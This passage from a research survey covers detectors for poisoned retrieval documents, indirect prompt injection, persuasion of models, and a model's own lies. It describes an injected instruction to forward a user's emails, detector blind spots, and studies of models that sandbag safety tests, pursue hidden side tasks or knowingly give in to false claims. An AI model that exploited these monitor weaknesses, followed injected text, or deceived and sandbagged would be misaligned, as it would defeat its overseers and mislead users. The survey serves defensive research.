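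*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention-based filter that can avoid the length problem by counting only the five or ten most-attended tokens in each document. The filter removes the document with the most attention, recalculates, and repeats until attention is spread evenly enough across the documents or it has removed as many as an attacker is assumed to control. The researchers set the threshold using clean documents from one dataset and one model, then reused it for other datasets, models and attacks. On multiple-choice questions about current events, the filter cut the success rate of one attack on Mistral 7B from 30% to between 8% and 10%. The underlying signal is weaker than that result suggests, because it identified the poisoned set only 78% of the time when given one clean set of documents and one poisoned set that had fooled the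 model, where guessing would get 50%.

Methods like this need poisoned documents to stand out from a mostly unpoisoned set. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors that look for unusual retrieval scores, the numbers the retriever uses to rank documents. Detection caught 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's target when one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, but none when all five were.

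### Checks on the text and the tests themselves

A defender can also check the documents without looking at how the answering model processes them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, look for words to which a language model assigns very low probability in context, and report removing over 90% of poisoned content. This suits attacks that insert unnatural strings of words to fool the retriever, but fluent falsehoods are harder to detect. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a filter based on text predictability raised no false alarms on one dataset but missed 93% of the documents from one fluent attack. A defender can also compare the documents with each other. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) flags a collection when the same few words strongly influence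 the answer across many documents, which can also reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

Many of these results may depend on how researchers made the poisoned passages. Kumar and Sahaym took a set of poisoned passages released with a well-known attack and deleted a piece of wording that the attack's code adds to every passage. The retriever still selected 93% of them, but the AUROC of RAGuard, a text filter they rebuilt, fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and the share of poisoned passages it missed rose from 19% to 76%. They didn't rerun RevPRAG or D-SCAN, but a detector that uses activations could rely on the same cue, because the model processes the same words. Of the 21 evaluations they surveyed, 12 (D-SCAN's among them) gave no false-positive rate for the threshold the defence would use.

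Detectors based on internal states also may not transfer to new document collections. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested several methods for detecting unsupported answers, including one that Ren, Luo and colleagues compared with D-SCAN. The methods performed close to chance outside the data they were trained on. Poisoning is a narrower target than unsupported answers in general, so D-SCAN might fare better, but its published tests all use the same attack method and the same copy of Wikipedia.

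False alarms matter because a defence usually acts on them by removing documents. TrustRAG, for example, removes clusters of suspiciously similar documents and then tries to resolve conflicts among the rest. Dahal and Xiong tested it on 100 questions with one poisoned passage each and found that it eliminated the attacker's target from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. Many of the new mentions were harmless because the model was rejecting the claim. After reading all 40 answers, they counted 16 attacks that TrustRAG had prevented and 6 that it had caused to succeed. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *CamoDocs* that defences that rely on clustering also do substantial damage on questions that the model can answer only from documents.

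### Four documents and one conflict detector

ProbeRAG, from *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), is built to detect disagreement between a document and the model's stored knowledge, which none of the detectors above clearly does. It splits each document into single statements and runs a probe on the model's activations for each one. The Llama 3.1 version was 97% accurate on held-out statements from its training benchmark and 82% to 88% on three other datasets.

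ProbeRAG, however, is designed for cases where the documents are right and the model is out of date, not for security. When the probe detects a conflict, the system makes the model attend *more* to the conflicting statement in the document. On one set of questions with deliberately altered documents, the full system raised the share of answers that matched the document from 49% to 92%. This is useful when the document corrects the model but harmful when the document is poisoned, and a deployed detector has no advance information about which is the case.

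Suppose it is December 2026 and a perfect conflict detector checks four documents for a model that has stored Malabo as the capital of Equatorial Guinea.

| Document | Claim | Stored answer | Flagged? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page about a known fact | The capital is Bata | Malabo | Yes | No |
| News report of the 2026 decree | The capital is Ciudad de la Paz | Malabo | Yes | Yes |
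| Planted page about an obscure fact | A false phone number for a small bank in Bata | None | No | No |
| Travel blog by someone who mixed up two cities | The capital is Bata | Malabo | Yes | No |

A filter that deleted every flagged document would remove the only true one and keep the false phone number. The model would then probably repeat the number, since *KScope* (2025) summarises earlier studies which found that models tend to follow the prompt when they are uncertain. No improvement to the probe would help in this case. Obscure facts are arguably also the more attractive target for an attacker, because people use RAG for things the model doesn't know.

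The planted page about Bata and the travel blog make the same false claim, so a conflict detector can't distinguish malice from carelessness. The difference hardly matters to the user, but it matters to whoever runs the system, because an attacker who planted one page has probably planted others. The detector also misses some honest mistakes. An old web page that still gives Malabo as the capital is now wrong, but the detector passes it because the page matches the model's belief.

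### Why the detector needs sources and dates

The planted page about Bata and the news report are the hardest pair to tell apart, because a model whose training ended in 2025 has no record of a decree issued in 2026. The model may have read about plans to move the capital, which would make the news report more plausible, but an attacker can also choose a plausible falsehood.

A document's date can help distinguish a falsehood from an update. If a page from 2019 says that the capital is Bata, it can't be reporting a change missing from the training data, which covers that period. A page from after the end of training could be either, unless it contradicts a fact that can't change, such as a person's birthplace. Facts that change over time, such as a country's capital, are also where *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) predicts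 intra-memory conflict, which would leave the detector without a single stored answer to check against.

The date has to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit. Kumar and Sahaym point out that some attacks already word their poison as a correction or the latest information, so a date in the text proves little. A system can log when it first retrieved a page and which site it came from, then check whether an independent source with a good track record, such as the World Bank in this case, reports the same change. Their detector can take a source's track record into account. But in their data the source's identity reveals whether a document is poisoned, so their results can't show how much using track records would help in practice.

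Sources still need to be checked, because Choudhary and colleagues assume that the honest documents agree and that at least two of them support the right answer. Soon after the decree, a retriever might return one report naming Ciudad de la Paz as the capital and nine older pages naming Malabo. If the model relied on the report, its attention would concentrate on that one document, and the filter could well remove it as poison.

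It is unknown how often existing detectors make this mistake. D-SCAN's clean documents come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is older than the Llama 3.1 model that Ren, Luo and colleagues studied, so they describe no events from after the model's training. Kumar and Sahaym dropped a planned test on legitimate updates. For each fact that changed after the model's training ended, such a test would pair a true report of the change with a planted falsehood about the same fact, matched in style and claimed date. On these pairs, a detector that measured only conflict should have an AUROC of about 0.5.

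## Flagging injected instructions and persuasion

People can manipulate a model with injected instructions or persuasion, as well as with false documents. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in text that the model should only read. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page about Equatorial Guinea, and the page might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger. This instruction changes what the model is doing but makes no factual claim, so a detector for it has to look for something other than a belief conflict. Persuasion changes what the model says and possibly what it represents as true, as when a user insists for twenty messages that the country's capital is Bata, until the model agrees.

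### Detecting a change of task

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built an early detector of this kind, called TaskTracker. It reads the activations of the prompt's last token twice, once when the model has processed only the user's request and once when it has also processed the outside text. Both times, the prompt ends by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. A linear classifier then looks at the difference:

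$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{request and text}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{request}}$$

Subtracting removes most of what depends on the user's own request. For example, suppose one number in the activation is 1 when the user wants a summary and 4 when the user wants a translation, and an injection adds 2. The number is then 3 for a summary with an injection and 4 for a translation without one, so the clean case scores higher. Subtracting the value for each request leaves 2 for the summary and 0 for the translation.

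Abdelnabi and colleagues made over 500,000 examples, mostly by inserting instructions into passages from question-answering datasets. They trained the classifier on harmless instructions, such as trivia questions, and tested it on malicious requests, jailbreaks and coding tasks. At the best layer, AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models. On a harder private dataset with long documents, code and emails, AUROC fell to 0.934, slightly below a commercial text classifier's 0.959. Retraining the classifier on similar data raised its AUROC to 0.989.

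In one test by Abdelnabi and colleagues, the clean passages contained a question as part of the prose ("you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?"), while the poisoned ones contained an instruction to answer the same question. The later layers of a small Phi-3 model separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.99. Nothing in either version was false, so the signal concerns instructions and not facts. The researchers suspect that the activations may capture structural features of the text, because detection already works in early layers.

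Later work studied agents, which use tools over many steps and can encounter an injection at any step. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They ran the agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. Just before each reply, the probe predicted whether the latest tool result contained an injection. AUROC was 0.934 to 0.979 on test cases whose applications, attacks and system instructions were all absent from training. They used those same test cases to choose each model's best layer, which probably inflates the figures a little.

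The probes also did well when another language model kept rewriting an injection until it fooled the agent, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on the two models tested. But this procedure selected rewrites only for fooling the agent, so it provides little evidence of how the probes would do against an attacker who knows about them.

Agents often obeyed injections that the probe had detected. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote software that starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions whenever the probe fires. This cut the success rate of the hardest attacks against Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%.

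To find out what the probes respond to, they wrote 128 candidate descriptions of the situation, asked each model which ones applied, and compared its answers with the probe's scores. "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match for any model. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." This could be called a belief about the conversation, but it doesn't conflict with anything in the model's stored knowledge.

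### Probes that learn the moment of the attack

The high scores on AgentDojo are weaker evidence than they seem. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, repeated the setup on six models and added a baseline that has no access to the model. It uses seven numbers, such as the agent's step count and the length of the latest tool output. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, because injections in the benchmark arrive at predictable moments and usually make the text longer. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had already given a similar warning about a single model that operates a computer from screenshots.

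Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with three kinds of case from the same point in the same task: one with no injection, one with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, and one with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also retrained the probe with the first two kinds as negative examples. The table gives the median share of cases flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

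| Case | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice, attack formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe ranked attacks above the matching clean cases with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications, but it also flagged nearly everything else. Retraining removed most of these false alarms in familiar applications, but in new ones it also made the probe miss many plain-text attacks. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the retrained probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications and 82%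 in new ones.

The timing problem affects TaskTracker less because it compares two readings of the same conversation. Attention Tracker, a 2025 detector, looks for attention heads whose focus shifts to an injected instruction. It might have a different weakness, but Kale and Vishwanath tested only probes on hidden states and a simple text classifier. The text classifier separated attacks from clean cases at least as well as the probe, but its threshold transferred badly to new applications, where it caught only 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for the probe.

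Companies already use such probes. Anthropic, for example, runs them on tool outputs across many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath. What the model believes is mostly irrelevant to detecting injections, so a developer who wants to stop them has no reason to start from a truth direction.

### Agreeing aloud or changing judgment

Belief becomes relevant again with persuasion. Suppose that in two hypothetical cases, a user argues that the capital of Equatorial Guinea is Bata, and a truth probe scores the statement "Malabo is the capital of Equatorial Guinea" after each message. The model gives the same answers in both cases and gives in at message 8, but its activations differ between them.

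| Message | Model's answer | Probe score for Malabo if the model only agrees aloud | Probe score for Malabo if its judgment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malabo | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Malabo, with some doubt | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 8 | Bata | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 12 | Bata | 0.93 | 0.10 |

If the model agrees only in its output, its answer contradicts what it represents as true for as long as it keeps agreeing, so a detector could catch the conflict at message 8 or message 12. If the model's judgment itself changes, the conflict disappears. At message 12 the model says Bata and represents Bata as true, so a detector that checks only that message finds nothing wrong. To catch the change, the detector has to keep the earlier scores and check whether the score has fallen.

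Another option is to ask the same question in a fresh conversation, where the stored answer should still be Malabo. Both methods would also flag a user who correctly tells the model about the 2026 decree.

The best evidence of models agreeing aloud comes from their written reasoning. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who argues for up to 25 turns and picks a new tactic each time. With false factual premises, four commercial models gave in on 25% to 51% of the questions within five turns and on 65% to 97% within 25. These figures include a few questions that the model got wrong from the start. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with a weakening position.

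Tang and colleagues analysed turns in which the model gave in and its reasoning was readable. In 50% to 89% of these turns, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed at turn 12, although in its reasoning it described agreeing as a lie and planned a correction that never appeared in the reply.

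This is encouraging for a detector of output conflicts, but Tang and colleagues didn't test one, because they read the model's text and not its activations. A monitor that reads the reasoning would catch the traffic-light case without a probe. The remaining turns also don't show that the model's judgment had changed, because a model can leave the correct answer out of its reasoning and still represent it internally.

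### When the truth direction flips

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did look at activations. They fitted a "factuality" direction on yes-or-no questions, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and followed it through several conversations. For each question they compared the score $\phi$ of the factual answer $a^+$ with that of the false answer $a^-$, then summed over the questions:

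$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

If the factual answer scores 3 and the false one scores −1, the question adds 4 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe now labels the false answer as the true one.

Their simplest test told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The margin turned negative even for basic science questions. The direction apparently tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues refitted it with opposite-day prompts included in the training data. With the new direction, the margin stayed positive for general questions in longer conversations. But in a conversation where the model speaks of the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god, the margin for questions about chakras still turned negative.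 The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains this better than the conversation changing the model's beliefs. When they had the model play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. Stories that were plainly fiction had much less effect. The role-play explanation fits poorly with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that playing historical figures barely changed how models represented the truth of their claims, though the two studies used different prompts and probes.

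Whatever the explanation, a fixed truth probe can score a false claim as true late in a conversation, which is a problem for a detector. The general questions suggest a partial remedy. A monitor could score the disputed statement and a few unrelated facts after every message. If only the disputed statement's score falls, the user's arguments are a likely cause. If every score falls, as on opposite day, the probe has probably stopped measuring truth. The monitor would need to know which statement is in dispute, and nobody has tested this method as a detector. The conversations in the study also weren't attempts to argue a model out of a plain fact, and Lampinen and colleagues replayed most of them to a model that hadn't taken part.

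Larger studies of persuasion measure only what models say and do. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety before and after ten rounds of discussion. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% when another model tried to persuade it with information. Reading alone had less effect, although Grok 4's stated position shifted in 27.2% of cases on political questions. Geng and colleagues leave internal representations to future work, so their results don't show how often a model agreed without changing its internal belief. Many of their questions also have no factual answer that a truth probe could score.

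### Belief Dominance

A truth probe scores one statement. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, instead measure which of two competing answers is stronger inside the model while it reasons. For example, the prompt states that the capital of France is New York, then asks for the capital. They copy an activation from the model's reasoning into a second run of the same model, where it replaces the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If any of the resulting texts mentions Paris, that activation counts as containing Paris. They call the share of activations that contain an answer its Belief Dominance (BD):

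$$\text{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\psi(\mathbf{h}_i^l, b), \qquad \text{difference} = \text{BD}(\text{stored}) - \text{BD}(\text{suggested})$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $L$ the number of layers, and $\psi$ is 1 if the activation contains answer $b$ and 0 if not. With 10 tokens and 4 layers there are 40 activations. If 24 contain Paris and 10 contain New York, the difference is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, in favour of the stored answer. The medians for factual questions were:

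| What the prompt adds | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the other answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an order to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

One false sentence reversed the balance in Gemma, but Llama still favoured its stored answer. A neutral mention of the other name had much less effect, so the measure doesn't just detect that the name is in the prompt.

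The measure may not capture belief. When a model gave the suggested answer, the difference generally favoured that answer too. This could mean that the model's judgment had changed, or that the activations reflected the answer it was about to give. The instruction to trust the user had the largest effect in both models, as one would expect if the measure partly tracks compliance. A model that reasons at length about why the user said New York would also have New York in many of its activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues list a comparison with the generated text as future work. Until someone makes that comparison, we can't rule out that counting how often the reasoning names each city would work as well.

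They also amplified the weaker answer in the activations, which shifted the final probabilities in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A shift in probability doesn't necessarily change the answer. The method has practical drawbacks as a monitor because someone has to name both answers in advance and each token requires hundreds of extra runs. The tests used single prompts, not long arguments.

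### Which truth judgments stay stable

Some facts may be easier to unsettle than others. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) test this with P-StaT in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. P-StaT counts the true statements that a model or probe first accepts and then stops accepting after a change in what counts as true. In the prompting version, statements about invented or fictional things precede the question, as in the Norminsk and Bikini Bottom examples above. In the probing version, they retrain a truth probe with those statements labelled as true. The table gives the share of initially accepted true statements that the models or probes stopped accepting, pooled over sixteen models.

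| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fiction | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2% | 0.4% | 59% | 43% |
| Uses of medicines | 6% | 0.8% | 66% | 60% |
| Word definitions | 47% | 6% | 53% | 45% |

In every row, labelling invented things as true again removed more statements than labelling well-known fiction as true. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity makes truth judgments stable. For cities, the probe evidence is weak, because labelling random noise as true removed almost as many statements (2.0%) as labelling invented places as true (2.3%). For word definitions, the gap between noise and invented things is large.

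The probing version never puts the invented statements in the prompt. Only the probe's labels change, and the activations stay the same, so the 2% in the first row describes how far invented places lie from real ones in activation space. It isn't evidence that the model agrees in its output while its internal judgment holds, and it doesn't show what happens to the representation of Malabo when a user argues for Bata. The result does suggest that a truth probe is less reliable for word definitions than for cities.

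### The missing test

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained linear probes on a small Llama model to estimate whether a person in a transcript had been persuaded, for instance to give to charity. In one conversation the estimate fell sharply when the person refused to donate, then rose again at the friendly goodbye. The probes don't measure the Llama model's own beliefs, and the paper suggests detecting manipulation only as a future use.

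None of these studies shows that a belief-conflict signal can flag a manipulative user. A direct test would take facts a model states correctly, have a simulated user argue against each one over many turns, as Tang and colleagues did, and run a truth probe after every message. It would also need matching conversations in which the user is right, such as one where the user reports the 2026 decree and cites a source. If the probe flagged both sets equally often, it would be detecting persuasion in general, and an operator who acted on its flags would stop users from correcting the model.

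## Training a detector for the model's own lies

A lie detector reads the model's activations on its own answer rather than on a document or a user's message. The hardest part is finding training examples, because models rarely lie spontaneously and their beliefs are hard to verify. Researchers have therefore trained detectors on substitutes, such as false statements, answers a model gives when told to deceive, and replies that contradict something earlier in the conversation.

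### True and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made an early attempt in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and ran them through two older models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B. They then trained a small neural network to predict from the activations whether each statement was true, testing it each time on a topic left out of training. At the best layer, the network was right 71% of the time for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. Asking OPT itself whether the statements were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave about 54% accuracy.

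In this experiment, the model read other people's statements, and the labels recorded whether those statements were true. The model itself wasn't lying, despite the paper's title. The classifier was also sensitive to wording. It scored "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" at 0.99 but "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which uses a rare word for the same thing, at 0.05.

A second test used 245 sentences written by OPT. Just under half were true, but at one layer the classifier labelled about 70% of the sentences true. Its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Choosing a better threshold on some of the sentences raised accuracy at the best layer to 71% on the rest. GPT-4, given only the text, got 84%. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) also found that the method generalised poorly to statements generated by models.

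Nobody had given OPT a reason to deceive, so many of its false sentences were probably honest errors. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model generates one word at a time and can't revise earlier words. After "Pluto is the smallest", it may be unable to finish the sentence correctly, and could then represent the finished sentence as false. Such sentences would be worth detecting, but their labels don't separate them from false sentences the model represented as true.

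### Contrasting instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe on a different contrast. They paired factual statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset with two instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, so that the probe would have to separate the instructions' effects on the same text.

For example, under both instructions the model's reply might begin "The Earth's tides are primarily caused by the". The missing words are "gravitational pull of the moon". If the probe were trained on those words too, the examples labeled deceptive would include a true statement. Von Klinski and colleagues say the original method used every token of the reply except the last five. Cooney and colleagues, who reimplemented it, removed the last five words and used the five tokens before the cut. Both versions train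 the probe on text that the model could still finish truthfully or falsely.

The probe is a logistic regression on the residual stream at layer 22 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. To score a new answer, it scores each token and takes the average:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t + b)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Averaging keeps one odd token from deciding the result, but it also dilutes a short lie in a long answer. If 5 tokens out of 100 score 4 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.2.

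Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on kinds of deception absent from its training data. In one test, the model plays a stock trader who acts on an insider tip and then hides this from a manager. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, and in a third it plays roles that give it a motive to lie. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers.

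They still concluded that the probe wasn't good enough to be a robust defence. They also warned that the threshold was unstable, since a small change, such as using a different layer, could greatly affect how many lies the probe caught.

This warning applied to their own results. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold so that 1% of *tokens* in harmless replies exceeded it, whereas the paper described a limit of 1% of *replies*. The two rates can differ a lot. Suppose every token scores 0.1 in 98 harmless replies of 100 tokens each, and 0.8 in two harmless replies of five tokens each. A threshold just above 0.1 flags 10 of the 9,810 tokens, about 0.1%, but 2% of the replies. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of lies caught in the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC figures.

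The training data also make it unclear whether the probe detects deception or the instruction to deceive, because every deceptive example contained such an instruction.

### Asking a follow-up question

A lie can occur anywhere in an answer, so it is hard to know which tokens to read. A follow-up probe avoids this problem by adding a question to the end of the conversation, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and reading the activations at the reply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had tried this method with their existing probe. Cooney and colleagues instead trained a new probe, Did-You-Lie, on conversations that contained the question.

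To build the training data, the researchers asked models which country a famous city is in and kept only the questions the models could answer under a neutral prompt. They then instructed the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. After the model answered, they asked whether it had lied and trained the probe on its activations at the "yes" or "no". A "no" could follow either an honest answer or a lie, so that word alone didn't determine the label. But a "yes" always followed a lie, because the researchers discarded conversations where an honest model falsely confessed.

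The wording of the question made a small difference. Asking whether the model had lied gave a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 across the models tested, compared with 0.79 for asking whether it had been honest or whether its answer was truthful. The best wording varied by model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't wait for the model to reply. They write the reply into the conversation themselves, which is called prefilling, and run the model on it twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No". If the earlier answer was a lie, "Yes, I responded truthfully" is another lie and "No" is honest. After an honest answer it's the other way round. The contrast score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two versions. For a probe with a separate score $s_\ell$ at each of $n$ layers, it is

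$$\text{contrast} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell}\big[\sigma(s_\ell(x_{\text{Yes}})) - \sigma(s_\ell(x_{\text{No}}))\big]$$

where $x_{\text{Yes}}$ and $x_{\text{No}}$ are the two versions of the conversation. The subtraction removes anything that raises both scores equally, as in these invented numbers:

| Conversation | Score with "Yes" | Score with "No" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer about a fraud trial | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
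| Lie about a cake recipe | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With "Yes" alone, the honest answer scores higher than the lie, perhaps because the probe reacts to talk of fraud. Using the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores correctly ranks the lie higher. For a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", the dishonest reply is "No", so the subtraction is reversed.

Adding a question doesn't always help. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a prefilled "Yes" without the contrast. The prefill made almost no difference when the probe's training data resembled the test data. On other data, for Llama models, it had no effect on one dataset, helped slightly on another and helped a lot on a third. For Qwen models, it made detection worse across datasets.

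### The FIBS dataset

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on one kind of statement, and Did-You-Lie used one kind of question. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a much larger and more varied training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. As described earlier, these falsehoods can be identified from the conversation itself.

Nineteen of the families, which contain 76% of the transcripts, start from existing datasets. The researchers take a conversation with a true or false answer, then add a follow-up question and a true or false reply. The label depends only on the final reply. The statements below come from the dataset, with the replies shortened.

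| Earlier answer | Reply to "Is everything you told me correct?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mars is named after the Roman god of war | Yes | Honest |
| Mars is named after the Roman god of war | No | Falsehood |
| The fastest animal is the sloth | Yes | Falsehood |
| The fastest animal is the sloth | No | Honest |

Each reply appears with both labels, so a probe that uses only the final word gets half of these cases wrong. To do better, it has to use the earlier answer as well. About a third of the replies to follow-up questions in FIBS are stock sentences of this kind, and most of the rest come from other models.

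Another 18% of the transcripts come from families in which models produce some of the falsehoods themselves. The models play social deception games such as Werewolf, negotiate, give in to a user who disputes a correct answer, or continue a conversation in which the assistant has been behaving badly. The remaining 6% cover special cases, such as misreporting a tool's output or giving wrong answers about a long passage from a novel.

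The researchers generated 455,899 transcripts and kept only those whose label four inexpensive language models all agreed with. They then evened out the number of messages and the length of the replies so that a probe couldn't use either to guess the label. Requiring all four models to agree produces clean labels but probably removes subtle falsehoods.

The probed model did not choose to tell most of the lies in FIBS. Another model usually wrote them, often under a hidden instruction, and the probed model processes them as if they were its own words. Gemma 3 27B and a version of it with refusals removed wrote 47% of the replies, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning. The probes therefore need testing on lies that the probed model produces itself.

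### Four probe designs

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on FIBS. Each used six layers spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The table gives figures for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model.

| Probe | What it does | Weights | AUROC on held-out FIBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Takes a weighted sum at the last token of each layer | 25 thousand | 0.925 |
| Multilayer | Runs a small neural network on the last token of each layer | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
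| Covariance | Measures how activations vary together across tokens | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | Runs a small transformer across tokens and layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

The linear and multilayer probes average their scores over the layers. For these two, the table gives the average AUROC of the single-layer probes, so the combined versions may do better. The covariance and axial probes read every token in the follow-up question and reply.

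The covariance probe joins the six layers' activations at each token and compresses them to a vector $\mathbf{g}_t$ of 64 numbers. Over $n$ tokens with average $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$, it computes

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\mathbf{g}_t-\bar{\mathbf{g}})(\mathbf{g}_t-\bar{\mathbf{g}})^{T}$$

and feeds features of $C$, along with a separately compressed average, to a linear classifier. Suppose there are only two numbers per token. One reply has the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average to (0, 0), so a probe that only averages can't tell them apart. But the two numbers rise together in the first reply, giving a covariance of 1, and move in opposite directions in the second, giving −1.

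The axial probe is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. It alternates between combining information across tokens within a layer and across layers at a token. This takes less computation than comparing every pair of activation vectors. With 100 tokens and six layers, there are 600 vectors and 360,000 possible pairs, but the axial probe needs only about 64,000 comparisons per block.

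### More data and larger models

To measure the effect of more data, the researchers trained probes on between 3,000 and 153,000 transcripts and tested them on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a side task. Going from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts improved AUROC for all four probes on all three models tested. Performance hadn't levelled off, but ten of the 12 improvements were 0.01 or less. The largest was 0.175, for the multilayer probe on the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

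The variety of families in FIBS mattered less than its design might suggest. With 39,000 transcripts on Qwen3.5-397B, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This comparison used only the agent tests, so variety might matter more for other kinds of lie.

The size of the probed model had a clearer effect. In both model families tested at several sizes, every probe did much worse on the smallest model. On the larger models, the four designs' scores were usually within 0.05 of each other. Kimi K3 was an exception, with the covariance and axial probes reaching 0.98 and the linear probe 0.89.

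At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each of the three largest agents also caught more side-task steps than the open-model text monitors. However, the agents' prompts included an instruction to pursue the side task. The probed activations could reflect that instruction, which the text monitors had no access to.

### Lies the transcript doesn't expose

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that contradict only what the model believes, not the conversation. They compared the probes with a simple baseline, the model's own answer probabilities. After the question "Did you respond truthfully?", this baseline is

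$$\log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Yes})$$

A model's answer probabilities can reveal a lie even when the model denies lying. Suppose a model is asked whether its previous answer was honest, and it gives "No" a probability of 2% after a lie and 0.1% after an honest answer. It will almost always reply "Yes" in both cases, but the baseline score, which requires no trained probe, is higher after the lie (−3.9) than after the honest answer (−6.9).

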